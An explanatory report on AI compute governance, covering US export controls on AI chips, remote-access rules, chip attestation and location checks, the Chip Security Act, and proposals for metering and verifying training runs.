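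According to the separability argument, chip rules should not affect ordinary products such as phone chips. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but notes that licensing has become very slow. Rules on manufacturers cover many designers at once, but a manufacturer knows less than the designer about what a chip is for, so a cautious manufacturer will also hold back harmless chips.

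### China's separate supply chain

None of these stages gives the United States direct control over a chip that Huawei designs and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures. American rules can only make such chips harder to produce, by restricting the equipment and memory needed to make them.

So far this has severely limited the quantity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, since export controls restrict what it most needs to grow.

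The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to leave Nvidia's software. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is moving its code from CUDA to CANN, the open-source software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of compute governance. The controls are not the only cause, however. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates China's plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its controls on advanced chips. The controls may have hastened a change that China already wanted, and developers who complete it become harder to influence through American hardware.

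### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that can't buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there offered computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

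ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These figures are rough, and in April ChinaTalk used a different model and put the overall share above a third.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply restricted chips to any data centre abroad that they know provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites that work as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed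 abroad may need authorisation if their use changes.

The limit is small compared with a leading cluster but still allows serious work. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so 760 chips of the same speed would finish it in about five months. A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, though training one large model that way would be hard.

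A rule about access matters especially for custom chips, because Google and Amazon have mostly rented theirs out. A TPU that stays in an American data centre is never exported, whoever uses it. The new rule doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to data centres abroad. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though it expects BIS to clarify this.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, including ones where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

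How much the rule achieves depends mostly on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that for every tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, China's supply for advanced training will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five to six months behind. The ChinaTalk article supports the rule, but its estimates are of the delay in computing power, which may be longer than the delay in what Chinese models can do.

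Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt, but the chips that run them can also train language models. The largest data-centre operator in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, which runs enormous recommender systems and also develops leading AI models. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". To apply the exemption honestly, an operator has to know what its customers' programs are doing, which it cannot learn from a chip's TPP.

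## Common hardware standards for verifying AI compute

A chip's specifications show how fast it can run, but not who has it, where it is or what it is doing. Regulators mostly rely on developers and operators to tell them these things. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report. Engineers have proposed building such checks into chips or around them, and a few already exist.

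| What the chip would show | Use to a regulator | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Matching the chip to a register of owners | Available on recent chips |
| Software | Confirming that nobody has altered the firmware, the chip's built-in control software | Available on recent chips |
| Location | Finding smuggled chips | Available for some Nvidia GPUs |
| Amount of work | Checking a reported training total | No working prototype |

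Identity matters most, because a location or a count of operations is worthless if it may have come from a different chip.

### From the stored key to the inspector's check

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, its software or its state, which an outside party can check. It depends on a root of trust, a small block of circuits that starts before nearly everything else on the chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded a project in 2022 to design one that any company could use, called Caliptra. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts the project, describes the process in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

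1. During manufacture, the factory burns a random number into the chip's fuses, tiny links that it can set only once. The chip derives a pair of keys from this secret, one private and one public, and the designer signs a certificate for the public key.
2. Each time the chip powers on, the hardware unscrambles the secret, uses it to derive the private key and erases the unscrambled copy.
3. Code that nobody can change after manufacture calculates a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware. It mixes the fingerprint with a secret to produce a new secret, and derives a new pair of keys from that. The first piece of firmware then does the same for the next piece.
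4. Each key signs a certificate for the one after it, which gives an unbroken chain from the designer to the firmware now running.
5. The inspector's computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns it with the fingerprints, signed with the last key in the chain.
6. The inspector's computer follows the signatures back to the designer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved firmware. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording.

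The mixing in the third step makes the firmware's fingerprint hard to fake:

new secret = HMAC(old secret, fingerprint of the next firmware)

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. If someone replaces the firmware, its fingerprint changes, so the chip derives a different secret and different keys, and the altered firmware can't sign as the original. Switching on a debugging mode, which could expose the chip's data, also changes the secret and keys.

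According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence software collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's own attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Intel also offers a verifier, which checks the CPU's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. A government that relied on either service to check GPUs would be trusting Nvidia to assess its own product.

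Passing the check shows that the firmware is genuine, but not which model the chip is training, because the user loads the training program later. A presentation at the 2023 Hot Chips engineering conference compared Caliptra to a door that records what enters a room but not how the room is decorated.

### Checking where a chip is

The time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request comes from at most 500 km away. If a server in Singapore got such a reply, the chip could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip alone would take at least 26 milliseconds. Congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The chip has to sign its reply, because otherwise a nearby computer could answer in its place.

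Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from such delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. For those older chips, an inspector has less reason to trust that a report comes from the GPU it names.

Nvidia described the software as "opt-in" and "customer-installed" when announcing it in December 2025. By early November 2026, it was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, it said that all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia's chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos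 verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 1.5% of the roughly seven million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it had shipped by October 2025. A smuggled GPU would probably not be among them, since its new owner could leave the software off. But a seller that knows which GPUs should be reporting has a reason to visit the site of any that aren't. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

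### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require such checks. It targets legally exported chips that later end up in China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had them.

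The bill has become more lenient. The version published by Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks. An amendment filed that August with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and limited the requirement to technology feasible at enactment. A House committee approved a revised bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

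The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people familiar with the negotiations as saying that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

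Nvidia now requires tracking of some of its own customers, which weakens the earlier claim by an industry group that includes Nvidia that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. However, nobody has shown that the software would defeat a determined smuggler. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that compulsory location features would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The risk depends on the method. A new function in the chip's firmware could well contain a flaw. Nvidia says its software can only read data and cannot change a computer's settings, which limits the damage. Physical inspection avoids this risk because it adds nothing to the chip.

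The Act covers exported chips and their locations, so even if it works perfectly, it will not help a regulator check how much compute went into a model. A developer that trains in the United States would have nothing to report under it.

### When the designer is also the user

Nvidia can require its customers to run Fleet Intelligence because they want to buy its GPUs. Google's TPUs mostly go from the factory to Google's own data centres, so there is no sale to attach a condition to. Export rules are a partial substitute, since they apply even when a company ships chips to itself. But a July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act from the House Rules Committee would have let an American-headquartered company regularly certify that it still had all its chips, provided the government was satisfied with the company's control over them. Google and Amazon could then have vouched for their own hardware.

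Attestation has the same weakness. With Caliptra, the designer signs the certificate that establishes a chip's identity. When Nvidia sells a GPU to a cloud company, the signer and the user are at least different companies. For a TPU in Google's own data centre, Google designs the chip, certifies it, decides which firmware is acceptable and trains the model. An inspector who checked the signatures would learn only that Google's statements were consistent with one another. Because most chip designers do not disclose how many chips they have, the inspector also would not know how many certificates to expect.

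CHIPS Alliance acknowledges part of this problem in its specification, warning that someone in the supply chain might obtain a certificate for an impostor chip. It leaves each designer to secure its own manufacturing. An independent party could record every chip's public key as the chip left the factory. Few foundries make advanced chips, so this would involve far fewer sites than checking data centres. Outsiders could then check chips against the list of keys, though the list would not show what the chips were used for.

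More chip designers also means more chips to review. An inspector can't trust a chip's signature without examining its root of trust, its firmware and how the factory handles its secrets, all of which may differ between chip families. If six designers each released a new chip every 18 months, reviewers would have four a year to examine. Operators have had a similar problem on a smaller scale when installing their own identity certificates, which until recently required a separate, proprietary integration for each chipmaker, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). A new common specification lets operators and their tenants install certificates in the same way on any chip that supports it. A regulator could perhaps use the same mechanism, though it wasn't designed for that.

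### Counting operations on the chip

A meter that counted operations would tell regulators most directly how much compute a training run used. Ansari describes three ways to build one.

The cheapest option is to adapt counters that chips already have. The H100 records its operations, memory accesses and power use to help engineers find faults. But firmware can access those counters, so the chip's owner might be able to alter the readings. The counters would therefore be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals, though they would suit a country whose companies broadly cooperate.

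A second proposal would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would stop its part of the chip when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a separate processor between the AI chip and everything else, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It could count operations without double-counting and enforce whatever rules its software contained. Its designers suggest building it around an open root of trust such as Caliptra. The processor would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single successful attack would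 defeat it. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

In April 2026, Ansari rated all on-chip metering as needing research and development, citing an assessment that no functional prototype existed. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years to become widespread. If they started at the beginning of 2027, most chips would have meters by some point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari argues that this is uncomfortably close to the period when manufacturing will remain concentrated enough for governments to insist on such features.

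A meter would also need a definition of an operation that works for every chip design. If a meter on the first TPU counted every cell in the grid, including those doing no useful work, it would report 64% more operations than Google's 600-by-600 matrices required. The EU also excludes results that a developer discards and recalculates, while a simple counter would include them. Regulators would therefore have to correct the readings differently for each chip and each run.

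### Checking a training run by repeating part of it

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without counting every operation. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and periodic copies of the model. An inspector would then pick chips at random, ask the developer to show which run had produced each fingerprint, and repeat parts of the training to confirm the answer. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could train on hidden chips.

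Random checks do not need to be numerous. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With one chip in ten involved, a sample of 29 gives a 95% chance. With one in a hundred, it takes about 300.

Repeating the training exactly is hard because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds each 4 in turn, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Both answers follow the rules of the number format.

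Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ slightly. The first TPU passed a running total through a column of up to 256 cells, while Nvidia's first tensor cores added four products at a time. Each training step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so small differences carry over and can grow. *DiFR* (2025), which is about inference, explains that even one kind of chip may give varying results, because the order of addition depends on how many requests the chip is processing. Programmers can remove much of this variation with specially written kernels, as long as the model, the software and the chip stay the same. An inspector could then require results to match exactly. *DiFR* predicts that inspectors comparing results from different chips will have to accept small differences.

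*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) exactly reproduced the training of two networks, with 23 million and 117 million parameters, across three GPU models at 32-bit precision. In its method, the trainer calculates at higher precision than the result needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it in opposite directions, the trainer records the direction used, and the auditor rounds the same way.

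This result is encouraging, but all three GPUs came from Nvidia, and Llama 3.1 405B is nearly 3,500 times as large as the larger network. Leading developers have also been moving to shorter formats to gain speed, and they would lose much of their computing power if they trained in longer ones just to allow an audit.

*SciCheck* (2026) accepts inexact matches instead. The trainer divides the run into short segments and commits to a record of them, using fingerprints that would expose any later change. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier repeats, so the trainer can't prepare just those. For each one, the verifier calculates:

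error = distance between the repeated and the claimed result/distance the repeated segment moved the parameters

The verifier sets the maximum allowed error by repeating segments of its own honest training run and multiplying the largest error it finds by a safety margin. With an illustrative largest error of 0.5% and an illustrative margin of three, it would reject any segment with an error of 1.5% or more.

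The tolerance becomes a problem when the trainer and the verifier use different chips. If the verifier sets a tolerance of 1.5% based on GPUs but the trainer used TPUs, errors in an honest run might reach 2%, and the verifier would reject it. Raising the tolerance to 6% to suit TPUs would leave four times as much room for a dishonest change. Ideally, the verifier would have the same chips as the trainer or measure the normal error for every pair of chip families. Five families make ten pairs, and a new chip generation or major software update could change the measured errors.

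Repeating segments takes little compute. If DeepSeek had divided its V3 training run into 10,000 equal segments, repeating 29 of them chosen at random would have taken about 7,700 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total. This would probably expose a developer that had falsified a tenth of the segments, but if only one segment were falsified, there would be a 99.7% chance that it was not among those repeated.

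Developers will probably object more to the loss of secrecy than to the cost. The verifier needs the model's parameters, the training data and the code to repeat a segment, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. With fingerprints, the developer has to reveal only the segments that the verifier draws, but one copy of the parameters is enough to steal a model. The verifier might therefore have to work on the developer's premises, with a computer that both sides have inspected.

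### Three ways to set a standard

Governments could require the same security component in every chip, set requirements that different chip designs can meet, or monitor data centres without changing the chips.

| | Common component | Equivalent requirements | Checks outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the best evidence of | Identity and firmware | Location and inventory | Rough scale and kind of work |
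| Cost | About 0.03% of a large chip's area | A separate design and review for each chip family | Low, since many of the meters and records exist |
| Maturity | Finished design, few public details of its use | Close to becoming US law for exports | In use, but untested against evasion |
| Main weakness | One flaw could affect every chip | Some designs will be weaker than others | Hard to identify AI work with certainty |

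Caliptra is the obvious candidate for a common component. CHIPS Alliance puts its size at about a quarter of a square millimetre, compared with 814 for an H100. It starts up in less than 200 milliseconds and is then mostly idle, so it should hardly affect the chip's speed. According to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), its code is free to use and open to inspection, and outside firms review each release.

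It is less clear how widely companies have adopted Caliptra. The specification says that Google and Microsoft have committed to putting it in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server products, but doesn't say whether Google's commitment includes TPUs. The list does not include Amazon or Nvidia, although Nvidia helped found the project. Bryankel, who works for Microsoft, reports "broad adoption" without naming a product. In *Caliptra* (2022), SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the standard in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers supplied to their data centres. Such requirements from large buyers could spread the standard without any law, though not to chips that other companies design for themselves.

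The founders have a commercial reason to want one design. In their Hot Chips presentation, they called the variety of roots of trust a "massive drain" on their operations. With one design, reviewers could also examine a single block thoroughly instead of a new one for each chip, though they would still have to check how each designer had connected it.

Chips that share a security block also share its flaws. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) lists five significant hardware vulnerabilities found between 2023 and 2025. Chipmakers can often repair firmware with an update, but they cannot change the Caliptra code that is built permanently into the chip at manufacture. The Caliptra specification also does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip, which a government with a good laboratory could attempt. Ansari therefore suggests designing treaty hardware to show signs of tampering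 reliably, like the seals that international nuclear inspectors use, rather than trying to make tampering impossible.

Whoever controls the standard could also gain an advantage. Anyone may use or contribute to Caliptra, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the project's four founders control the trademark and decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Amazon and smaller chip designers have no vote, and China would be unlikely to accept a standard run by four American companies. If a government made Caliptra compulsory, it would have good reason to ask for a more representative committee.

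Equivalent requirements let companies use different methods, so the government doesn't have to favour one company's technology. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would have accepted software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including regular visits to count the chips. Nvidia could use its Fleet Intelligence software while a rival used something else. But the government would have to judge whether a visit every few months was as good as a signed reply every day, and companies would tend to choose the cheapest method it allowed. This approach could also entrench Nvidia's software if officials start to treat it as the benchmark because it was the first on the market. Fleet Intelligence also collects far more than location, including power use, errors and how busy each GPU is. Customers can read the code to see what it sends, but some will not want a supplier to have those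 details, especially if they are developing their own chips.

Checks made outside the chip don't need its designer's help, so they work for GPUs, TPUs and Huawei's chips. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari cites programs that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were AI training, and the program was right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, it would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the others. The accuracy figure comes from users who were not trying to hide anything, and Ansari found no systematic test with users who were.

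Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and it is only a rough measure of compute when the mix of chips is unknown. Network traffic can be more informative, because chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data at nearly every step. But many TPUs exchange this data over Google's own links, so an inspector who monitored only the ordinary data-centre network could miss most of it. When a company runs its own chips, there is also no outside provider keeping records of how they are used, so a regulator would have to install its own meters or rely on the company's.
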